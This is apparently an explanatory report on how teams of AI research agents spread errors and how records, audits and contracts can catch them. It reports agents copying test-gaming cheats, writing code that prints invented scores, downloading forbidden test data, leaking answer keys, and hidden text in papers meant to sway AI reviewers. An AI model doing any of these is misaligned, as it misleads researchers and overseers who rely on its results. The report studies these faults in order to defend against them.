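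Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record listed it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end in those where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results come from one of two problems, and no agents cheated on the other.

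In these experiments, the agents spread a habit rather than a false fact. Every agent had the rule in its instructions and could run the tests itself, so an agent that copied the cheat was not misinformed about the rule. It also left evidence of the cheat in its code, which a check of that run could find. By contrast, Tuesday's agent in the invented group followed its instructions, and its code contains no fault.

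A habit of cheating also survives a handover less well than a false number does. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A false number passes easily through written notes, as Monday's did. A habit of cheating can also create false facts, because a cheat that passes an automatic test produces a score that other agents may use.

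Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. A research group therefore can't use the results to estimate how often its agents will start cheating, or how quickly cheating would spread in other kinds of work.

### Following the people who went first

People also adopt one another's conclusions. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can lead to an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence and follow those who decided before them.

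Suppose researchers judge a new method one after another. Each has one piece of evidence, which points to the right verdict 70% of the time. She hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the first two researchers both say that the method works, the third should agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because it is one piece of evidence against two. The fourth knows that the third would have agreed regardless, so she learns nothing from that verdict and should also agree with the first two. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred matching verdicts could rest on the evidence of two people.

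In this version of the model, a long line of researchers settles on the wrong verdict about 16% of the time (0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²)), and adding more researchers doesn't help. If 51 researchers each voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong far less than 1% of the time. Cascades rest on so little evidence that one careful test can overturn one, if it is published with its evidence as well as its verdict.

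It is unclear how readily AI agents form cascades. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models reach near-total consensus and correct very few errors, while smaller ones stay more independent. But *Steering the Herd* (2025) found that language-model agents overreact to evidence against their existing view, so they ignore their own evidence only when the consensus is stronger. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), herding shrank and sometimes vanished when agents discussed a question instead of seeing a count of their peers' answers. If this carries over to research, a note that three runs agree may cause more herding than a discussion of how each run got its answer.

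In a well-known 2009 case study, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how a weakly supported claim spread through the scientific literature and became accepted as fact. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations about the claim.

He found that authors favoured studies that supported the claim and neglected those that weakened it. Papers with no new data repeated the claim, which added citations but no evidence. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Each author may have added only a small distortion, but a newcomer to the field would have found a large literature that seemed to agree.

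Part of a result's path can also be invisible. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* studies authors who learn about a paper from a second paper but cite only the original. Readers may assume that these authors read the original, when they relied on someone else's account of it. Similarly, Thursday's agent in the invented group seemed to have studied the model but had only read Monday's list.

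### What agents gain from sharing

A group could prevent much of this by stopping its agents from reading one another's work, but it would probably get worse results. Gao and colleagues tested this approach in AutoScientists, the leaderless team of nine agents, by removing the shared records and the agents' comments on one another's work. Each agent worked alone, and the total budget for experiments stayed the same.

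| Task | Measure | Agents that share | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel | Accuracy score, higher is better | 0.867 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | Odds ratio, higher is better | 0.924 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to proteins in blood | Correlation, higher is better | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model | Prediction error, lower is better | 0.9777 | 0.9833 |

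Sharing helped on all four tasks, though the table has no error ranges and the first gap is small. One likely reason is that agents with a shared list of dead ends don't waste experiments on them. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, the agents must confirm it with a second random seed before everyone builds on it. Mistakes in the list of dead ends are harder to notice, because nobody is likely to try a listed idea again.

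Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, also found a gain. They asked a laboratory of agents to improve a small model's score on 500 mathematics problems by finding better ways to prompt it. The model started at 70.2%. After 40 papers, a laboratory that could read its own earlier papers had raised the score to 78.2%, while one that could not had levelled off below 74%. Three laboratories that read one another's papers raised it to 79.8%, and passed 76% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory that read its own. Together, the three wrote 120 papers instead of 40, at about three times the cost. These scores are the best of many, so they are probably somewhat too high.

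Sharing was dangerous in the same experiment because some of the agents' papers contained results that did not match their experiments. In some cases, the agents had written code that printed realistic-looking scores without running an experiment. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figure. But each paper became available to the other laboratories as soon as an agent submitted it, so agents could read invented results before a person had looked at them.

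### Laboratories that had not communicated

*AgentRxiv* let laboratories share everything at once. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a system that keeps laboratories more separate. It has about ten thousand AI researchers, organised into laboratories that compete for computing time. A person called the mayor issues calls for proposals, and a panel of AI judges scores the proposals. Laboratories present their results at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which one is ahead.

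The mayor first asked for improvements to the early training of language models. The laboratories came to focus on "growth", which means building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One of the first laboratories found a small gain but could not say whether growth would still be better if the compute used to train the small model were counted too.

A laboratory that had no part in the earlier work rebuilt the whole training process to test the claim. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, even counting the small model's training. Several other laboratories that had never communicated with one another tested the same claim, and their answers did not all agree. The mayor has since issued a new call to settle the question.

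The disagreement is useful because it shows the mayor that the 30% figure may depend on something the laboratories did differently. If they had all used the first laboratory's code and data, they might have agreed and learned much less. But Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with other ways of organising the same amount of computing, and no outsiders have reviewed the laboratories' papers. The laboratories were also not fully independent, since the mayor wrote the later calls in response to earlier papers.

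Agents that share their work find good ideas faster, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent agents. A group can get some of both benefits by letting its agents share freely while they explore, then testing the findings that matter in a few separate runs. These runs need to be given the claim, but not the files, code or results behind it. This takes more work because the runs repeat what the group has already done.

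Telling agents to stay apart may not be enough to keep their work separate. In one Research City project, the laboratories had separate identities but ran on the same machines. An agent listed the jobs running on those machines, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. To properly test the invented group's 30% figure, an agent without access to Monday's list would need to ask the model all 2,000 questions again and grade the full answers.

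## Can AI agents check one another's work?

One agent can check Monday's agent by asking the small model all 2,000 questions again. Reading Monday's report or script would take less work. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents are very good at checking numbers against well-kept records, fairly good at checking code against claims, and much worse at judging whether a conclusion follows, especially if they see only the written report.

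### Reading the report, opening the files and running the code

In the invented group's honesty study, an AI reviewer that reads only the report can object that the comparison model had no further training. A reviewer that also opens the code and logs can discover that 200 test questions got into the training data. If it can also run code, it can remove those questions and count the false answers again. This step matters because finding a fault doesn't show that it changed the result.

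Agents can find some faults in code that people easily miss. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, passes on an example from Carlisle Rainey of Florida State University. A researcher writes N(0, 2) to mean a normal distribution with a variance of 2, but the statistics program Stan reads the second number as the standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. The script runs without an error, and its formula looks the same as the one in the paper.

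Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much tools help AI reviewers find errors. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers. The errors ranged from typos and slightly wrong figures to an abstract that contradicted the paper. The table compares Claude Opus 4.7 with and without tools for running code and fetching other papers, under much the same instructions.

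| Type of error (astrophysics papers) | Caught by reading alone | Caught with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 79% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 71% |
| Misreported citations | 21% | 27% |
| General issues | 58% | 56% |
| All | 53% | 61% |

The ranges around these figures are wide, often 10 points or more on either side. The pattern still makes sense, because running a calculation helps find errors in numbers and equations but not contradictions in the text. The low score for citations also makes sense, because the reviewer could look up the cited papers but didn't have to. Skepthical, a reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues that always retrieves them, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature already.

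The choice of model mattered more than the tools. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Two small models trained specifically on peer reviews caught almost nothing, even in machine learning, the field those reviews came from. Saying that an AI reviewed an analysis is therefore not very informative without naming the model and what material it could access.

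Most of the twelve reviewers had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers. But each planted error was objective and confined to one identifiable place. Reviewers raise many more doubtful objections when they have to judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

### 936 agents and a journal of their own

The broadest test so far of whether AI agents can check one another's work is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit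 papers. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models that anyone can download, so other agents could check the results by running code.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. When agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected something they had claimed before the study came out, often within hours. This result is about as good as possible for the most basic check, which is whether a number matches the right file.

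In the final week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents per review. At that price, the invented group could get three reviews of each of its 60 weekly reports for about $7.

The reviews were less informative than you would expect from their number. Referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all drafts were broken, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a draft was broken from 50% to only 52% (11 out of 21), so a reader would learn almost nothing from it. The objection was not entirely unreasonable, since the corrected drafts still had the limitation, though they now disclosed it. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell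 a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

An accident showed what the referees were missing. When the panel stopped because its credit had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious mismatch between code and claim in each of them:

- a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
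- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' objections by turning them into scripts and running the scripts on the submitted data. About half of the objections that referees had called major (77 of 156) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120). The referees' labels were informative, but a group that ignored the minor objections would have missed nearly a quarter of the 101 that overturned the conclusion. Maier concludes that agents find mistakes reliably only when they run the code. That seems right, though reading was still useful because it produced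 the objections to test.

### Misread results and an AI's score for rigour

The agents were worst at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, the agents treated a non-significant difference as proof of no effect. The agent journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions, although some of those flags were probably false, given how its referees behaved. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on requests and presented the plot as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A ledger can't catch this kind of mistake, because every point would match its file.

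These findings fit poorly with the study's best-known result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Two Gemini models scored 202 agent papers and 202 recent human preprints from the text alone, and gave the agents' papers about two points more out of ten for both rigour and careful claims. But according to Maier, all 21 text-only judging set-ups in the study failed a basic test that used text with its words scrambled. The agents may have scored higher mainly because their papers look careful.

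The overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 didn't differ significantly from the human ones. I put more weight on this difference between laboratories than on the comparison with humans, since it suggests that how a laboratory organises its agents matters a great deal.

The agents' work was also less original. In continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), only 20% of agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of human papers accepted at leading conferences. The gap is very large, though the comparison favors the human papers because they had already passed a selection process.

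Maier doesn't report how many hours people spent checking, and most of the evidence about quality comes from other agents or AI judges. Nobody reports having had experts check the code for a random sample of the 936 studies, which would be the obvious way to estimate how many faults the agents missed. The listed contents of the public archive include the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs, but not the agents' step-by-step working logs. Without those logs, an outsider could rerun a study but might not be able to tell how many versions the agent had tried first.

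### Altered claims and the records that expose them

An agent with access to the files can still fail to find the right one. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how much this depends on how a system keeps its records. Their own research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves each question it investigates as a separate entry, with the report and a copy of the code. An audit agent that takes no part in the research can search all the entries.

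They compared it with two other systems that had worked on the same problem, classifying stars whose brightness varies. Kosmos, another AI research system, left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and outputs. An ordinary coding agent left one large folder of logs, code, data and figures.

The researchers took 50 claims from each system's report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections of claims. An AI auditor then had to identify the false claims and cite evidence from the records. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of altered claims the auditor found with the share of its flags that were correct. An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flags one unaltered claim scores 0.96.

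The best auditor scored 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's records. It did worse with the other two systems' records, and the drop was larger for weaker auditor models. When the auditor had only the reports, its scores fell to 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.14 for Kosmos and 0.32 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims as altered would score 0.67, so these auditors probably missed most of the altered claims.

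The errors that the best auditor missed show why tidy records help. One altered claim said that 58.7% of the stars had data from a particular colour filter, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits of Kosmos caught this, because the obvious summary didn't give the number and only pointed to the file that did. The researchers also deleted a warning in the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion, and the evidence for it was available but scattered across several experiments.

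Queen and colleagues point out that this test checked whether a report matches its records. If the analysis was wrong from the start and the report described it accurately, the auditor would find no mismatch. They also designed both the system and the test, and the claims came from a single task. Still, the gap between 0.965 and 0.27 with the same auditor is large, and it is hard to see how a stronger model could recover a true number from a report that contains only the false one.

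Audit agents can help people too. In one trial, eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. The four who had the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while the four who could also question an audit agent found an average of 3.5. The groups were very small, and the second group also had fuller records, so the difference may not be entirely due to the agent. The reviewers also questioned the agent's claims. One challenged an alleged error by pointing to a figure, and the agent withdrew it.

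An audit agent also found a real problem in DiscoveryAgent's own work on a protein project, where the system had downloaded the held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it. The auditor traced the download to a particular round, so the researchers could go back to the end of the fifth round, block the source and continue from there. With only a final report, they might not have noticed the download, and if they had, they would probably have had to start again.

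### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same family missed the same kinds of problems. A model's training affects both the methods it uses and the ones it flags in review. If it was trained on thousands of scripts that choose the best version by its test score, it may write such a script itself and then fail to flag one when reviewing. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove this tendency, because it comes from the training and not from a memory of having written the script.

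Suppose a group's reports contain 100 faults, 20 of which no model in one family can detect. Each review by a model from that family catches 70% of the other faults that remain. The first review finds 56 faults, a second brings the total to about 73, and a third to about 78. Further reviews by the same family can't bring the total above 80, although each one adds another approval to the reports. A reviewer from a different family might catch some of the remaining 20.

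A model may also favour work that resembles its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains that early studies of this "self-preference" had trouble telling bias from good judgment. For example, a strong model may always prefer its own answers to those of a much weaker model because its answers are better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges of the same answers. The study used four families of freely available models, each with a larger and a smaller version, so that no model judged its own text. Every family judged every pairing, making 9,312 judgments in total. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with a tie counted as half a win.

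| Family that wrote the answer | Wins with a judge from the same family | Wins with judges from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did three to eight points better with a judge from the same family. The likely cause is familiarity, since judges could predict text from their own family much more easily. Controlling for this in the statistical model removed 61% of the effect, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused it. A simpler method, comparing how each judge treats its own family and the others, would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

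The order of the two answers mattered far more than the model family. In 55% of cases, a judge picked a different winner when the researchers swapped the order. A group that uses AI to choose between two reports should ask the judge twice, once in each order, and treat a reversal as a tie.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, reanalysed data from an earlier study of AI bias towards AI-written text and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. Models seem to favour model-written prose in general. If so, a panel of different models could still be too lenient towards agents' reports. The study by Awuni and colleagues also used old models as judges, and the answers they judged were responses to general prompts. An average preference of about seven points for familiar prose is much less serious than a reviewer missing a leak because it would have written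 the same script. Neither study measures how often reviewers miss leaks for this reason.

### Do mixed panels work better?

The obvious remedy is to use reviewers from different developers. Agents4Science, the 2025 conference with AI first authors, did this. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) describes how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6, with the same instructions.

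The three models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48. The papers differed in quality, so some agreement is desirable, and this correlation can't be used in the earlier formula for how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. The models differed more in their average scores, which were 2.3 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.2 for Gemini. A paper needed an average of 4 to reach the next stage, so the typical paper would have passed with Gemini as the only reviewer and failed with either of the others.

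Human experts scored the 79 papers that passed the panel's review. On average, GPT-5's and Claude's scores differed from the experts' by about one point, and Gemini's by 2.7 points. One paper was "technically flawless" in Gemini's review, but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. The experts didn't read the papers that the panel rejected, so the conference's results can't show how many of those were good.

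AI reviewers that read text can also be manipulated. Bianchi and colleagues caught two submissions containing attempts to influence the AI reviewers, and Torres describes published papers with hidden text in their figures instructing AI reviewers to be positive. A research group's agents might find the same trick if they compete for a reviewer's score, even though they have no careers to advance.

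The evidence on whether mixing models catches more errors is inconclusive. Skepthical combines readings by Claude, Gemini and GPT models to look for general issues. It caught 82% of them in astrophysics, compared with 73% for GPT-5.5 alone, but the difference could be due to chance. In machine learning, both caught 84%. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their comparison can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of Skepthical's other features.

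The mix of models on a review panel affects its decisions. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of outcomes changed with the panel's make-up, measured against an evenly balanced panel. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that Torres describes, draws its review panels from different model families where it can. That seems a sensible default, since it costs little, but a group should first find a good reviewer. A second opinion from a model that catches 12% of errors will not help much, however different its training was.

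### A coordinator, an executor and a reviewer

Some teams give agents separate jobs to try to make their checks independent. Torres summarises an account by Yue (Shawn) Shen, whose team used agents to design proteins for a competition run by Anthropic and the biotechnology company Adaptyv. One agent coordinated the work, another carried it out and a third reviewed it. Shen found that the separate reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

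*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for physics experiments. A manager agent coordinates the others, which can reject one another's work or ask for changes at every stage. A safety agent has to approve each experiment before it starts. The agents that judge claims don't see the same conversation as the agents that make them, which the designers hope will make agents less likely to confirm their own ideas.

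A reviewer with a separate context doesn't see the justifications an agent has built up over hours of analysis, which removes one cause of bad reviews. But the reviewer usually gets its instructions from the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator in the invented group writes that "I don't know" never counts as a false answer. The executor scores the answers that way, and the reviewer confirms that the script follows the instructions. Neither has checked whether a model that refuses 400 questions has become more honest. The group could give the reviewer the original research question and withhold the coordinator's plan until the reviewer has written down how it would have run the test. Nobody in these examples tried this, but it would take almost no extra work.

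In the protein competition, a laboratory made and tested some of the designs, a check that no agent could pass by persuasion. But an AI, following a prompt, chose which entries to test. The organisers published the prompt but no documentation of the software that ran it. If the AI rejected a good design, the laboratory would not have discovered the mistake.

### Scale or independence?

One view is that only AI review can keep up with the volume of AI-generated research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a short description of a topic or field and told them to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced a large body of notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that they would need months to review all of it, and they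 released it unedited. At four cents per review, having agents do the reviewing as well is an attractive option.

The opposing view is that AI review makes people more confident in a result without providing an independent check. Ten approvals from copies of the model that did the analysis may be little better evidence than one, and Redwood Research's experience suggests that AI reviewers can prefer work that overstates its results. A group that trusts such approvals could end up worse off than one that knows its results are unchecked.

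A reviewing agent's independence from the author matters much more when it approves work than when it objects. If an agent objects that test questions leaked into training, anyone can remove those questions and see whether the result holds. That check works even if the agent wasn't independent or reasoned badly. An approval gives others nothing to test, so its value depends entirely on how likely the agent was to notice a fault.

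The first view is correct for the first level of checking, which is whether a number matches the right output file. The file either contains the number or it doesn't, so a person can settle any dispute in minutes. The invented group spends 15 minutes per analysis on this check, which would take 15 hours a week for all 60 analyses. Once its records are in order, the group has little reason to keep doing the check by hand.

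The first view is also mostly right about the second level, whether the code does what the report describes, as long as the agent opens and runs the code. The main danger is that a check passes after testing something slightly different from the claim. Torres gives the example of a result OpenAI published in November 2026 on how fast computers can multiply matrices. It came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step. The Lean proof covers only calculations without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division. Verifying the steps doesn't reveal that gap, so somebody has to compare the two statements.

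On the third level, whether the design supports the conclusion, both views are partly right. Agents can easily raise objections and can often run the missing comparison. The 77 major objections that overturned a headline were useful, whoever raised them. But if ten copies of one model find nothing wrong with a design, the design may have faults that the model tends to overlook. A person who knows the field should still look at any design the group intends to rely on.

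Agents can do replication, the fourth level, at scale when it is purely computational. Using a different model family for the second attempt takes little extra effort and helps because the same model may repeat its own mistake. When the evidence comes from patients or cell cultures, more AI review can't replace collecting it again.

The second view is right about the fifth level, what a result means. The misread null results support it, as does a much larger study of research ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including the leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the level of agreement among human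 peer reviewers. The gap between automated judges and scientists may therefore shrink in fields that collect such ratings, though predicting which ideas experts will like doesn't establish whether those ideas are true.

Even a perfect check of correctness doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result. There is now a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, but Torres reports that nobody yet understands it. In November, three mathematicians proposed a joint project to turn it into a proof that people can read and to study the new mathematics it contains.

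## Which records and automatic tests let someone verify a result without redoing it?

In the DiscoveryAgent test, the best audit agent found nearly every altered claim when it could search orderly records, but probably missed most of them when it had only the report. These records have to be created while the analysis runs, because a random seed or an overwritten file usually can't be recovered afterwards. Ordinary programs can then do some of the checking, and in mathematics a program can check a whole proof.

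### The record behind one number

The invented group's honesty report lists a false-answer rate of 11% for the retrained model. A *provenance record* links such a number to everything that produced it. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for the 11% | Problem it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 110 false answers to 1,000 test questions | The report misquotes the figure |
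| Data version | Test questions, version 3 | The agent used an older test set |
| Code version | Scoring script as saved on Tuesday at 14:10 | Somebody changed the script after the run |
| Settings | Answers of up to 300 words; "I don't know" is not a false answer | Cut-off answers, or an unexpected definition of "false" |
| Random seed | 17 | A rerun gives slightly different answers |
| Software | Versions of Python and each library | A rerun crashes or gives another number |
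| Output file | Scores from run 42, one row per question | The figure comes from a trial run |
| Checksum of the output file | 9c41…e07b | Somebody changed the file after the run |
| Depends on | The retrained model from run 41 and the questions from run 38 | An earlier result turns out to be wrong |

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a different code, so a matching checksum shows that the file is the one the run produced.

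A reader can now check the 11% in about a minute by computing the checksum, comparing it with the recorded one and counting the rows marked false. She doesn't need to run the model or even have a copy of it. The record won't show whether test questions leaked into the training data, but it identifies the two files she would need to compare to find out.

A reviewer needs the seed and the software versions only for a rerun, but a rerun often fails without them. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that reran 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code, results and text) whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 of those gave the original result. Missing or broken software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

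An agent that writes its own record may describe the run it meant to carry out rather than the one it did. K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, therefore keeps a log that its agent has no tool to write to. The application itself adds a line for every action, giving the time, the model, the inputs and a checksum of each file the action read or wrote. If somebody fixes a bug and redraws a figure, the application flags any notebook entry that cites the old version.

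The log doesn't yet record software versions or random seeds, a serious gap that Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge. They compared K-Dense BYOK, their company's own product, with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks. Every K-Dense BYOK result came with a record of its software, and none from the other two platforms did. But the agent had written those records itself, so the comparison didn't test the log. One of the two rivals, Anthropic's Claude Science, keeps a software record inside the application, according to its documentation, so the record may exist but not reach a colleague who receives only the exported files.

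### A notebook that exposes later edits

The K-Dense agent runs commands with the user's own permissions, so a command could presumably still alter the log file. A hash-chained notebook is designed to expose that kind of change. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1),

where H is a method such as SHA-256.

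Suppose Monday's entry records that the small model can't answer 600 of the 2,000 practice questions, and on Friday somebody changes the 600 to 400. The fingerprint of Monday's entry changes, so it no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's entry. To hide the edit, the person would have to recompute every fingerprint since Monday, which a program can do almost instantly. The group should therefore keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the notebook's owner can't reach, for example by emailing it to a colleague every evening. The recomputed fingerprint for Thursday's entry would then differ from the one in Thursday's email.

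The chain protects only what somebody wrote down, so it cannot reveal an experiment that nobody logged. It also does not check whether an entry is correct. If Monday's script cuts off the model's answers and reports 600 unknown questions, the notebook will preserve that wrong number. The chain is most useful for establishing the order of entries. If a group enters its analysis plan before it has any results, nobody can later replace the plan with one that fits the results better.

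### Finding everything that used a bad result

When a result fails, a group can use the "depends on" line to find everything that relies on that result. Here are six analyses that use Monday's list, directly or indirectly, or share a conclusion with it.

| Analysis | Inputs it lists | Suspect if A fails | Suspect if C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Practice questions the model can't answer | None | Failed | No |
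| B. Training examples based on that list | A | Yes | No |
| C. New test questions | None | No | Failed |
| D. Model retrained on the examples, with its test score | B, C | Yes | Yes |
| E. The model's weakest subjects | A | Yes | No |
| F. Plan for a larger experiment | D, E | Yes | Yes |

When A fails, a program searches for every analysis that lists A and finds B and E. It then searches for those that list B or E and finds D and F. The only analysis that lists D or F is F, which the program has already marked, so it stops. Four of the other five analyses are now suspect, and the group can keep using C.

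The group should suspend these four rather than delete them, since some may still hold after the correction. It repairs A, reruns B and E, then reruns D, and finally reconsiders F. Fingerprints can shorten this work, because if a rerun produces exactly the same file as before, anything that depends only on that file can stand. For example, a correction to C's script that leaves every test question unchanged would clear D and F at once.

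Mathematicians already use dependency maps of this kind. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the prime number theorem whose "blueprint" lists every statement in the proof and the other statements each one depends on.

Tracing works less well when a dependency isn't recorded in a file. The colleague who heard on Wednesday that the model lacks a third of the answers may have planned an experiment around that figure without opening the list. Tracing finds too many dependencies when every agent starts by reading the group's shared notes. The file log then links every run to every note, so one wrong line could suspend a week's work. Agents can state which line they relied on, but the group must then trust the agents' own account again. K-Dense BYOK labels these links "declared" and never treats them as observed.

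### What the files cannot reveal without the plan

A *study contract* goes further than a record because somebody approves it before the run. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose that it should fix the question, the data, the models to compare, the measures, the expected runs and the evidence each claim will need. It should also say who may approve changes and which decisions the agent may make during the study. A program then compares the finished study with the contract. If the contract lists 24 jobs and 20 succeed, the study has to account for the other four.

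Their main argument is that no reviewer, however capable, can tell from the results alone whether a report is complete. Suppose the honesty report gives results for three random seeds. If the approved plan called for three, the report is complete, but if it called for five, two runs are missing, perhaps because they went badly. The reviewer receives identical files in both cases, so any verdict other than "I can't tell" will be wrong in one of them.

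The argument is sound, but it applies only to faults that leave no trace in the files. Waks and Glocker illustrated the difference with eight small study packages, each with a clean version and a version containing one planted fault. Eighteen AI models judged the packages without seeing the contracts.

| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Approved and executed versions have different fingerprints | 18 |
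| Compared models got unequal seeds, training or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim extends beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Package lacks files on its own list for rebuilding the study | 17 |
| The job that ran differs from the approved one | 16 |
| Output file doesn't match its checksum | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were divided | 2 |
| Required results file is absent | 1 |

The models caught 94% of the first six faults, which all put a contradiction in the package, and 8% of the last two, where something was missing. But they never marked a faulty package as clean. Their instructions were to abstain if they lacked the evidence, and they mostly did.

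A simple program caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Waks and Glocker point out that the comparison favored the program, because it had the contract and a rule written for each fault. They also made up all eight pairs themselves. The result supports the modest conclusion that a reviewer needs the plan to notice what is missing. A group could act on that without new software by giving its reviewers the original request along with the report.

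Research changes direction, so an agent that has to follow a fixed plan could end up ignoring what it learns. To address this, the paper proposes approving the rules for changing course rather than every step, and labeling anything outside those rules as exploratory. So far the researchers have built only the small part that handles retries. They also warn that an agent rewarded for fulfilling contracts may learn to propose trivial studies.

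### No evidence, no claim

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system in which an agent can't report success unless a program finds the evidence. Before a run, three agents must approve a contract that names the files and measurements the run will produce, and they reject placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, a program queries MLflow, a common tool for logging experiments, and blocks the claim of success unless the run exists, has finished and has produced the promised files. If the contract requires particular measurements, the program also checks that they fall within the agreed range.

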